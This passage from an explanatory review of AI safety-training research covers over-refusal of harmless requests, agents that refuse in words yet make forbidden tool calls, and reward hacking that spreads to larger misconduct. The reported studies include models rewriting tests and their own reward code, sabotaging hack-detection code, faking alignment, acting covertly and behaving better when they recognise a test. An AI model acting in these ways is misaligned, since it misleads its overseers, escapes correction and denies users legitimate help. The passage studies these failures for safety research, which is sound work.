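4. Supervised fine-tuning uses the remaining reasoning and answers but leaves the policy out of the request, so the trained model has to recall it.
5. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing or complying correctly.

The method could extend further than fixed refusals because a policy can cover cases that none of its examples mention. OpenAI's 2024 paper introducing it claims better generalization outside the training distribution. But the model has to recognize that a policy applies. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. It answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one with more suspicious wording. In the published excerpts of its reasoning, o3 cited the policy only for the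 request it refused. One hand-picked example can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that wording can still affect whether a model refuses when it has been trained to reason from a policy.

### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, keeps the written policies but asks what the answer would enable. The fine-tuning examples show three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

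$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ measures helpfulness and $s$ measures compliance with the policy, both from 0 to 1. Safe alternatives count as helpful. The table gives invented scores for four replies to a dangerous request.

| Reply | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
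| Useful answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

With the fixed penalties in the first section, a large enough reward could outweigh the robot's penalty for crossing the circle. Multiplication prevents this for severe violations, which earn no reward however helpful the response is. A minor violation can still be worthwhile, as the last row shows.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models, meant to differ only in their safety training, on about 9,000 real ChatGPT requests. Safe-completion training improved safety more than refusal training on dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It roughly matched refusal training on the rest, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests. They think the additional failures were mostly low-severity, which would fit the incentive in the table's last row.

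GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. In the matched pair, human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policies rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

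The tests withheld no category or language from training, and the requests probably resembled those in training. They show that the model handles ambiguous requests better when training penalizes dangerous content than when it penalizes the wrong decision to comply. They do not establish how the model would treat a kind of harm that no policy describes.

### Refusing harmless requests

Refusal training can also make models refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each reply in a safety dataset into a standard refusal and an explanation of why the request is harmful. Models learned from the standard refusals to rely on surface cues, such as the word "shoot" in a question about where to shoot a good photo. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level.

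Zhao and colleagues' results suggest another cause for refusals of harmless requests. When their models refused such requests, the models' internal representations at the end of the request still indicated that it was harmless, so the models appear to have classified the requests correctly but refused them anyway.

Current open models differ widely. Neuwinger and colleagues measured how often each model answered translated harmful requests and refused their harmless twins.

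| Model | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless twins refused, HarmBench | Harmless twins refused, WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | 3.5% | 17.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 31.8% | 45.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3% | 7.7% | 12.8% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 4.6% | 6.1% |

GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers at the same low rate on HarmBench, but GPT-OSS-20B refused nine times as many harmless requests. Frequent over-refusal is therefore not necessary for safety, at least on these requests.

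The absolute rates are less certain. Human reviewers agreed with only 65 percent of the harmless labels they checked, and often disagreed because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful. If the same share holds throughout, debatable labels could account for all of GPT-OSS-20B's refusals on HarmBench, but not for all of its 45.1 percent refusal rate on WildGuardMix. Refusal rates differ even more between other tests. One Qwen3.5 model refused 2.8 percent of the safe requests in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, and 79.8 percent of those in OR-Bench, a larger set of borderline requests. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of OR-Bench is in fact harmful, which explains only part of the difference.

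Over-refusal also varies by topic. In *aiXamine*, the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 41.1 points on over-refusal tests and 16.8 on safety tests, so a model's overall over-refusal rate may be a poor guide to how often it refuses harmless questions on a particular topic.

Additional safety training can change how often a model refuses harmless requests in ways that an English test would miss. In Neuwinger and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning raised Olmo-3-7B's refusal rate for harmless versions of HarmBench prompts in other languages from 2.7 to 28.4 percent, and DPO then lowered it only to 19.8 percent. The English rate was 10.3 percent before the training and 10.1 percent after it.

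## Does safety training in chat hold when a language model uses tools?

A chat model can usually avoid causing harm by declining a harmful request, because the harm would have come from its text. Many companies now run the same models as agents. The developer gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a database. The model writes a tool call, a line of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Separate software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a final message or reaches a step limit.

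Moving a language model from chat to tool use is a deployment shift. The input now includes web pages and records as well as the user's request, and the harm comes from what the model's tool calls do. For example, someone rating only the text of a command to delete user 7731 would find nothing objectionable, even if running it would cause harm.

### The same requests in chat and as tasks

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compared chat models with browser agents on 100 pairs of harmful requests. In one pair, the chat version asks for an email that persuades someone to share their social security number, and the browser version asks the agent to write that email to a particular address. The harm was in what the agent typed in 47 tasks, and in what it did on a site, such as guessing passwords, in the other 53. A language model judged most of the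 results, counting attempts at harm whether or not they succeeded.

Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o attempted 12 percent of their harmful requests in chat and 74 percent as a browser agent, without anyone trying to trick it. The agent built on GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67 percent, while those built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted 11 and 10 percent. Refusal declined least in those last two models.

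*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks, each requiring two to eight simulated tools. It also includes versions of some tasks that need only a written answer, to allow a comparison with chat.

| Model | Refused as agent | Refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% |

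All four models refused less often as agents than in chat, but the gap is small for the Claude models. The percentages are consistent with a set of 44 requests, which would mean a difference of only three requests for each Claude model. Newer versions have since replaced all the models in both studies.

Rewriting the requests matters because a chat model without an email account may reply that it can't send email, which looks like a refusal but isn't evidence about the model's safety. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts refusals on grounds of harm separately from statements of inability. An agent's standing instructions can also make it refuse less often. AgentHarm's default instructions pressured the model to act by telling it to call all necessary tools and ask no follow-up questions.

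*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta and Saha, October 2026) still found a gap between chat and tool use. It used 2,304 prompts that present the same requests in text only, with tools, and with tools plus adversarial wording. With tools and ordinary wording, the models' behaviour diverged from refusal on 10 to 52 percent of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. Some of this could be chance, since a model that refuses a borderline request once in chat may answer it there on a second try. Repeating the chat test would show how much of the gap is chance.

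### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent can also refuse a request in writing while carrying it out with a tool. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured this in six models acting as assistants in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each assistant had four or five simulated tools, and fixed rules defined which calls were forbidden, such as fetching patient records. A run counted as a mismatch if the model attempted a forbidden call but its final message refused the request and revealed no personal data.

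In some runs, the model was also given a safety instruction to check that each action was authorized before calling a tool. In others, it was encouraged to call tools first and proactively. The percentages in the table are out of about 750 runs per condition.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, safety instruction | Mismatch, neutral | Mismatch, safety instruction | Mismatch, encouragement |
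|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

A model can have a low mismatch rate because it seldom refused in words, so the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more informative. When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79 percent. For Claude, the share was 7 percent. With the safety instruction, it ranged from 1 to 31 percent across the six models.

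The experiment had no chat-only condition, so it can't show whether the models would have refused the same requests without tools. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each domain used jailbreak techniques, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, and the published rates combine these with the two plain requests. The results do show that an agent's refusal message is poor evidence of what the agent did.

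The order of events also matters because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message the model wrote after its last tool call. A model might fetch a file, notice that it contains private data and only then decline to pass it on. They argue that the query is already a violation, which is reasonable if the data leaves a protected system at that point. But such a model hasn't announced a refusal and then ignored it.

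Claude's good result is also hard to interpret. It made no tool calls in 74 percent of the neutral runs, and when Cartagena and Teixeira counted only runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time. They conclude that Claude mainly avoided tools. But a model that recognizes a harmful request and properly declines it also makes no calls, so excluding those runs leaves out proper refusals too. To tell whether Claude was refusing harmful requests or avoiding tools in general, one would need to know how often it used tools on legitimate requests.

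Other agents have refused a request and carried it out in the same run. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes one that declined to help submit spam after it had submitted it. In the browser study, GPT-4o twice apologized that it couldn't assist with research on smuggling cash, then ran the search.

In chat, one refusal is usually enough, but the browser software kept prompting the agent for another step, so the agent had to keep refusing. If an agent has an 88 percent chance of refusing at each of ten steps, independently, the chance that it refuses all ten times is $0.88^{10}$, or about 28 percent. Real steps aren't independent, and one action may not be enough to cause the harm, but an agent that refuses as reliably as a chatbot at each step could still be much less safe than the chatbot.

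Training could even strengthen the mismatch. Suppose that a developer trains an agent with a score $R$ that depends only on the final message $z$ and ignores the tool calls $u$ that came before it. The update rule for refusal training then becomes

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\big(R(z)-\bar R\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x,u)\big].$$

If an agent makes a forbidden tool call but ends with a well-written refusal, and its score is above average, the training update makes both the call and the refusal more likely. This example is an illustration and doesn't describe any company's method. Kumar and colleagues similarly suspect that models may have learned to satisfy a safety score by writing a refusal, without learning to stop the action itself.

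Cartagena and Teixeira propose that a model produces text and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the text. In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced private data with a redaction mark in its message but put the real data into a tool call. But the two processes can't be entirely separate, because the written safety instruction reduced forbidden calls in all six models.

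### Can training make actions safe at all?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that the problem lies deeper than a lack of suitable training data. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a text is harmful depends on the text alone. A model can learn this from labelled examples, and withholding the text prevents the harm.
2. Whether an action is harmful depends on authority. If $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ exercises and $A$ is the authority the user granted, the action oversteps whenever $\text{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$. It also matters whether the instruction came from the user or from something the agent read, such as a web page.
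3. The model's input contains neither $A$ nor the true source of the instruction.
4. Training can therefore teach only surface features that tend to accompany harmful actions. Safety has to come from a check outside the model, by a system that knows $A$.

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) points out that an authorized security agent may need to find a vulnerable function and show, in a closed test environment, that an attacker could reach it. The same work could be an attack elsewhere. Refusal rates miss agents that overstep while doing a harmless task. An agent that tidies a folder using access to the whole account gets the same score as one that uses access to only that folder, because neither refused.

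The first step is too strong because the same text can help a legitimate user or a malicious one, as with the dual-use requests that led OpenAI to adopt safe-completion training.

The argument depends on its third step, and the conclusion follows in cases where that step holds. If a model receives identical inputs for an authorized and an unauthorized request, it is equally likely to act on either. The agent that couldn't tell an obstacle from harmless floor had the same problem.

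But the inputs often do differ. A developer can list the user's permissions in the instructions, and software can mark which text came from a web page. Even without such help, the task rules out many actions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that looks up medical records when a user wants recipes. The paper suggests that a language model could use the action, the user's task and the history so far to judge approximately whether the action serves the task.

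Li and Zhao's opening example also counts against the third step. An agent retrieves a passage containing an instruction to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by removing a particular user. A model with extra training against planted instructions carried out such attacks 78 percent of the time, while the same model without that training refused. The input must therefore have contained enough information for a model to decline.

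The example better supports the paper's separate claim that safety training can make a model less safe. The extra training taught the model to look for words that usually accompany attacks, and this request contained none of them. Models with such training also failed at the first step of 47 to 77 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 percent for the original model. The training therefore produced both over-avoidance and missed hazards, as one would expect if the penalty had become attached to a surface feature.

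All of this evidence comes from Li and Zhao's own earlier studies of planted instructions and excessive permissions, which don't cover users who openly ask for harm. One AgentHarm task asks the model to order a forged passport. No permission makes that acceptable, so missing information about authority can't explain why a model does it.

Results for MOSAIC's tool-using models suggest that training aimed at agents helps in such cases, though MOSAIC's built-in safety check may account for part of the gain. In the browser study, chat models with a few simple tools refused about as often as they did without them, and Kumar and colleagues infer that developers had already included tool calls in safety training. It is unclear whether the gap has narrowed with newer models, because the three studies are not directly comparable. The browser study used plain requests, Mind the GAP used mostly jailbreaks,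 and Gupta and Saha counted only requests that the model had refused in chat.

### Missed harm, weak refusal or a long input?

As with requests in low-resource languages, an agent might fail to detect the harm, or detect it and still not refuse. A long input might also distract the agent.

Length alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Kumar and colleagues put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before each chat request, and harmful answers increased only for Gemini 1.5. This test doesn't completely rule out long inputs as a cause, because an unrelated article may distract a model less than a page it is working on. But Cartagena and Teixeira found agents that refused in words and acted anyway in runs that averaged only one to three exchanges with the model, so this mismatch doesn't require a long history. The change in wording doesn't explain the gap either, since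 Kumar and colleagues' test with simple tools used the browser versions of the requests. The remaining explanation is the full agent set-up, with its live pages, record of past actions and repeated steps.

Models sometimes fail to refuse harmful tasks even though they can recognize the harm. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity, GPT-4o's refusal rate on AgentHarm rose from 48.9 to 82.6 percent. Unless the instruction simply made it refuse more of everything, GPT-4o could identify about two thirds of the harmful tasks it had previously failed to refuse. The instruction may, however, have prompted it to check for harm it had not detected before.

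A model's written reasoning gives more direct evidence. Cartagena and Teixeira sorted unsafe runs by keywords and found that in 222 of Claude's 254, Claude had identified a risk or an attack in its reasoning before proceeding. They don't know how accurate the sorting is. In one run, Claude recognized a jailbreak and resolved to follow good security practice. It then requested four sets of production credentials, reasoning that the access controls would stop anything improper, and in that run they did. Claude still judged the calls legitimate, so even this example partly involves a failure to recognize harm.

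Gupta and Saha restored the activations linked to refusal during tool use to the values they had in chat. This prevented only some of the unsafe calls, so a weakened refusal signal explains part of the safety gap between chat and tool use. The change worked mostly by making the model use its tools less, rather than by making it choose safer calls. Pushing the activations further in the same direction nearly eliminated unsafe calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output.

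Experimenters could test whether failure to recognize harm explains the rest by measuring the separate harmfulness direction that Zhao, Huang and colleagues identified, using the same requests with and without tools. If the harmfulness score falls when the model has tools, the model is failing to recognize the harm. If the score stays the same while refusals fall, the model recognizes the harm but fails to act on it.

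## Does penalizing one kind of misconduct in a language model reduce others?

An agent may order a forged passport because its user asked for one. Agents also misbehave without being asked, for example by faking a test result, deceiving their users or using access that their tasks don't require. Developers can penalize the kinds of misconduct they have thought of, but they need that training to discourage other kinds too.

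Much of the evidence concerns reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. For example, a model that can't write a working program may rewrite the test so that any program passes. If the developer rewards passing tests, training strengthens this behaviour just as it would strengthen good programming.

Under the earlier account of shared features, penalizing a model for rewriting tests may or may not reduce other misconduct. If the penalty weakens a general feature such as "cheating", the model may also become less likely to lie about its work. If it weakens only a narrow feature such as "edits the test file", the model may cheat in another way.

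### A penalty for tampering with files

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) tested this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine several numbers to reach a target. One file holds the puzzle and the model's answer, and another holds the test. The model returns both files, so it can cheat by changing the target or making the test accept anything. Each attempt has two scores. $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is 1 if the returned test passes, and $R_{\text{true}}$ is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. An attempt counts as reward hacking if $R_{\text{proxy}} = 1$ and $R_{\text{true}} = 0$. Training rewarded only $R_{\text{proxy}}$ and correct formatting.

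Only two of eight models learned to cheat from this reward alone. More did so after the experimenters fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2 percent of which happened to involve cheating. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96 percent of the puzzles by altering the test.

The model also began to cheat on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, but by a different method. It wrote programs that just returned the expected answers to the tests it could see. Cheating accounted for 38 percent of its solutions that passed those tests, up from 3 percent in the original model.

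Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the training with a penalty $p$ of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 for tampering:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model solves the puzzle} \\ 1-p & \text{if it cheats} \\ 0 & \text{if the test fails.} \end{cases}$$

Penalizing a model for editing files also reduced how often it cheated by hard-coding answers. The cheating rate fell below 20 percent on the puzzles, from 38 to 15 percent on HumanEval, and from 14 to 3 percent on a harder set of problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. These figures compare the penalized model with one that had the same training without the penalty, as a test of novel hazards requires.

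It is less clear that the penalty taught the model to be honest. The penalized model still cheated on HumanEval five times as often as the original model. The penalty may only have limited how much cheating the model learned on the puzzles, so that less carried over to other tasks. A useful control would be a model trained on the same puzzles with a test file it couldn't edit. If the penalized model cheated less than this control, the penalty would have taught it something that removing the opportunity to cheat didn't.

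The penalty was also mild. If the model solves a puzzle honestly with probability $q$, an honest attempt earns $q$ on average and cheating earns $1-p$. Even with $p$ at 0.75, cheating earns more whenever $q$ is below 0.25. A penalty above 1 would make cheating worse than failing, just as entering the lava was worse than waiting in the gridworld.

The HumanEval problems used the same two-file format as the puzzles, and the instructions again said the model would be rewarded only if the test passed. Transfer to a less similar task might be weaker.

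### From small exploits to larger misconduct

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study of how misconduct spreads, trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded gaming the score. The early tasks rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. A task withheld from training then gave the model access to the code that calculated its own reward. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, about 0.14 percent. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 attempts.

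Denison and colleagues also tried to undo the effect by retraining the model not to game the early tasks. Tampering with the reward became less common but didn't disappear, so correcting mild misconduct reduced a more serious kind that the retraining didn't target. Adding ordinary training against harmful behaviour to the series of tasks didn't prevent the tampering.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) review research on reward hacking. They note that the tasks were artificial, that the rates were low, and that nobody has confirmed that such generalization emerges under natural conditions.

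A later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), came closer to natural conditions by using coding tasks from the company's own reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about possible exploits, through documents or instructions, and then trained it on tasks where those exploits worked. Once the model had learned to reward hack, it also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time, although nothing in its training had rewarded sabotage.

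Ordinary reinforcement learning may have a milder effect of the same kind. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. It tests them in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one, a customer service agent could withhold a rating link from angry customers.

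The models gamed the score 32 to 170 percent more often after the training. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere, so the effect was weaker in settings less like the coding and mathematics that dominated training. Some of the increase may come from greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a larger difference between two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training consisted mainly of supervised fine-tuning, exploited flaws in 0.6 percent of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training used only reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. Because the models differ in all of their later training, reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

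### What later safety training repairs

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave their misaligned model standard safety training based on human preferences, using ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Refusal training has likewise not fully carried over from one setting to another.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that a test can easily miss the misconduct that remains after training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws. Such training had earlier made models give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They then fine-tuned the model on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest chat. It passed the standard test questions but gave malicious answers again when instructed to format its reply as Python code.

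*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misbehaviour completely. The two results are compatible if the harmless examples changed how the model responds to ordinary questions but left its response to code-like prompts mostly unchanged.

Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on 90 percent flawed code and 10 percent harmless chat gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard questions, but to 25 percent when the prompt asked for Python formatting. Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised examples, so they didn't test whether a penalty would leave the same gaps.

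MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that worked better: preventing the model from learning to reward hack, using more varied prompts in its safety training, and telling it during training that reward hacking was acceptable. With the last method, called inoculation prompting, the model still hacked in more than 99 percent of attempts, but other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent.

The success of inoculation prompting suggests that whether hacking leads to other misconduct depends on what general pattern the model learns from it. Using an exploit fits a pattern of cheating if the instructions forbid it, but a pattern of following instructions if they permit it. A penalty for hacking might therefore prevent other misconduct mainly by keeping the model from learning the general pattern of cheating.

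Inoculation prompting also has limits. When Dubiński and colleagues used it in supervised fine-tuning, the model behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt had the opposite meaning. This effect was weaker when the model trained on its own replies, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works. Permitting reward hacking through training documents instead of a prompt was less successful. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent wider misalignment when the model later learned to hack.

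### Training against covert actions

The largest reported improvement comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. The team measured covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it or deliberately doing badly on a test.

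Researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason from written principles against covert action and deception, an approach OpenAI had already used for refusals. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and covered more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. The training also largely removed hidden goals that the researchers had deliberately trained into a model, although further probing still revealed some misbehaviour.

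These results show broad transfer to new situations, but it is less clear how much of it was transfer to new kinds of misconduct. The written principles prohibited covert actions in general. If the model had learned to apply them, deliberately failing a test would be a new case of a rule from training, even if no training task had involved failing tests. The method also combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be attributed to a penalty alone.

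The models may also have behaved well because they recognized the tests. Their written reasoning often mentioned that someone might be evaluating their alignment. When Schoen and colleagues altered the reasoning, strengthening this belief made covert actions less common, and weakening it made them more common. They therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests.

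A simple calculation shows how much recognition a complete explanation would need. Suppose that o3 never acts covertly when it recognizes a test, and that training left its behaviour in unrecognized tests unchanged. Its covert rate in those tests would be at least the original 13 percent. For the overall rate to fall to 0.4 percent, the share of unrecognized tests could be at most

$$\frac{0.4}{13} \approx 3\%.$$

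The trained model would thus have to recognize at least 97 percent of the tests. That would be remarkable, but the model's written reasoning doesn't rule it out, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. A smaller effect is more plausible. If o3 recognized half of the tests and never acted covertly in those, its covert rate in the other half would be 0.8 percent, compared with 0.4 percent across all tests.

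Tests can also exaggerate misconduct. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that many scheming experiments use unrealistic situations, and that some may show only that a model can scheme when prompted, not that it tends to in real use.

### Repairs that don't carry over

Other attempts to improve behaviour have had narrower effects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to develop training methods against ten faults in small language models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents tried to improve a model's score on several tests of one fault, while the researchers kept another test hidden from them. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on the hidden test.

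The researchers chose each hidden test to involve the same mechanism as the tests the agents had used. They note that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms, and that a remedy for one may not help with the other. Success on the hidden tests therefore shows that a remedy can transfer to new examples of the same fault, but doesn't show that it transfers to other faults.

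Using several tests was essential because gains on one did not reliably carry over to others. When the agents optimized for a single test of planted instructions (prompt injection), their best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. On one related test, the same method closed only 2.0 percent of the gap, and on another it made the score worse by 11.9 percent of the gap. When agents optimized for a single set of harmful requests, their winning methods improved the score on that set but had almost no average effect on three other sets.

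Training can also make a different fault worse. For example, one technique for making a model's answers more consistent can reinforce the model's existing bad tendencies. When Chen and colleagues later used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they had it work on all ten faults together and rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them. In the main experiments, however, they scored each method only on the fault it was meant to fix and on general ability, so it is unclear from those scores whether a method for reducing deception also reduces reward hacking.

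Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained one model to follow several rules at once. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on documents and examples based on a short constitution, then rewarded answers that a judge model considered consistent with it. The rules told the model to be honest, to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. (The other two, a liking for certain cheeses and for America, made it easy to check that the training had worked.)

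The rule about evaluations carried over to some exploits but not others. The trained models cheated less on short writing tasks with a flawed scoring rule, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases. On software tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, they cheated about as often as the original model. They lied less under pressure early in training, but by the end they were lying almost as often as before. In a test of harmful actions by agents, two of the three trained versions behaved somewhat worse than the original.

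Khursheed and colleagues next trained the models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible programming problems rose from 3 to 38 percent, and the models with a constitution learned to cheat too. Adding rewards for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. Schoen and colleagues' training against scheming had lost little of its effect under further reinforcement learning, but that later training was meant to improve general abilities and did not reward misconduct.

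Some effects of the earlier training lasted. The models with a constitution still cheated less on the short writing tasks. In a separate experiment that rewarded harmful answers, their rate of lying hardly rose compared with the original model's. Good training may therefore limit how far new misconduct spreads even when it can't prevent it.

A monitoring model caught a smaller share of the hacks by models with a constitution than of the hacks by the original model. More generally, penalizing visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to hide the misconduct rather than stop it.

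Low rates of misconduct on easy tests may also mean that the models had little reason to cheat. Thaman found that models with almost no reward hacking on standard tasks did more of it on harder versions. Safety training may have taught these models to prefer an honest solution when they can find one, without teaching them to accept failure when they can't. Removing opportunities to cheat, for example by hiding files that contained answers, cut exploits by 88 percent without reducing success on the tasks. Like a runtime shield, this measure prevents misconduct without changing the model.

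### Does bad behaviour spread more readily than good?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow field made models misbehave widely, while fine-tuning on good advice in the same field did not. Like many of these results, this gives the impression that bad behaviour spreads easily and good behaviour doesn't. But the test measured misbehaviour, and a model that rarely misbehaves to begin with has little room to improve on that measure.

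Suppose a model misbehaves on 2 percent of test questions, and narrow bad training raises this to 20 percent, increasing the odds of misbehaviour about twelvefold. Good training with an equally strong effect would cut the odds by the same factor, leaving a rate of about 0.17 percent. In a test of 100 questions, the bad training would add about 18 failures. After the good training, the model would probably have no failures, but the original model would also have none 13 percent of the time.

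The next table applies the same measure to some of the results above.

| Comparison | Behaviour measured | Rates | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B, then after training that rewarded cheating | Hard-coded answers, HumanEval | 3% to 38% | Up 20 times |
| Rewarded cheating, without and with a penalty | Hard-coded answers, HumanEval | 38% to 15% | Down 3.5 times |
| Rewarded cheating, without and with a penalty | Hard-coded answers, LeetCode | 14% to 3% | Down 5 times |
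| o3 before and after training against scheming | Covert actions | 13% to 0.4% | Down 37 times |

By this measure, the biggest change is an improvement. That doesn't show that good behaviour spreads more readily than bad behaviour, because Schoen and colleagues taught a general principle, while the training on puzzles rewarded one narrow exploit. The penalty in the puzzles only reduced the reward for cheating. A fair comparison would need equally narrow lessons, similar amounts of training and a model that starts with a moderate rate of misconduct, so that the rate could rise or fall.

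The starting model also matters because most language models have already had extensive training in good behaviour. Another good example is close to what the model would have written anyway, so training on it changes the weights only slightly. A bad example is less familiar and changes them more, and it could have broader effects for that reason alone.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites research arguing that it is easier to make a model misbehave broadly than to make it misbehave on only one task. That would help explain why narrow bad training spreads, but it doesn't compare how bad training spreads with how good training does.

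*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) comes closest to a two-way comparison. It uses reinforcement learning on tasks where breaking a contextual rule, such as a limit on the model's authority, earns more reward, although the model can complete the task without breaking it. Violations could become frequent even when such tasks made up a minority of the training. They carried over to new tasks and scenarios, as did the safe behaviour of models trained to respect the rules. The safe behaviour also adapted when models received wider permissions, so they hadn't simply learned to always avoid an action. But the results concern new situations in which a model can overstep its instructions, and don't establish whether learning to respect those limits would also make it less likely to lie.
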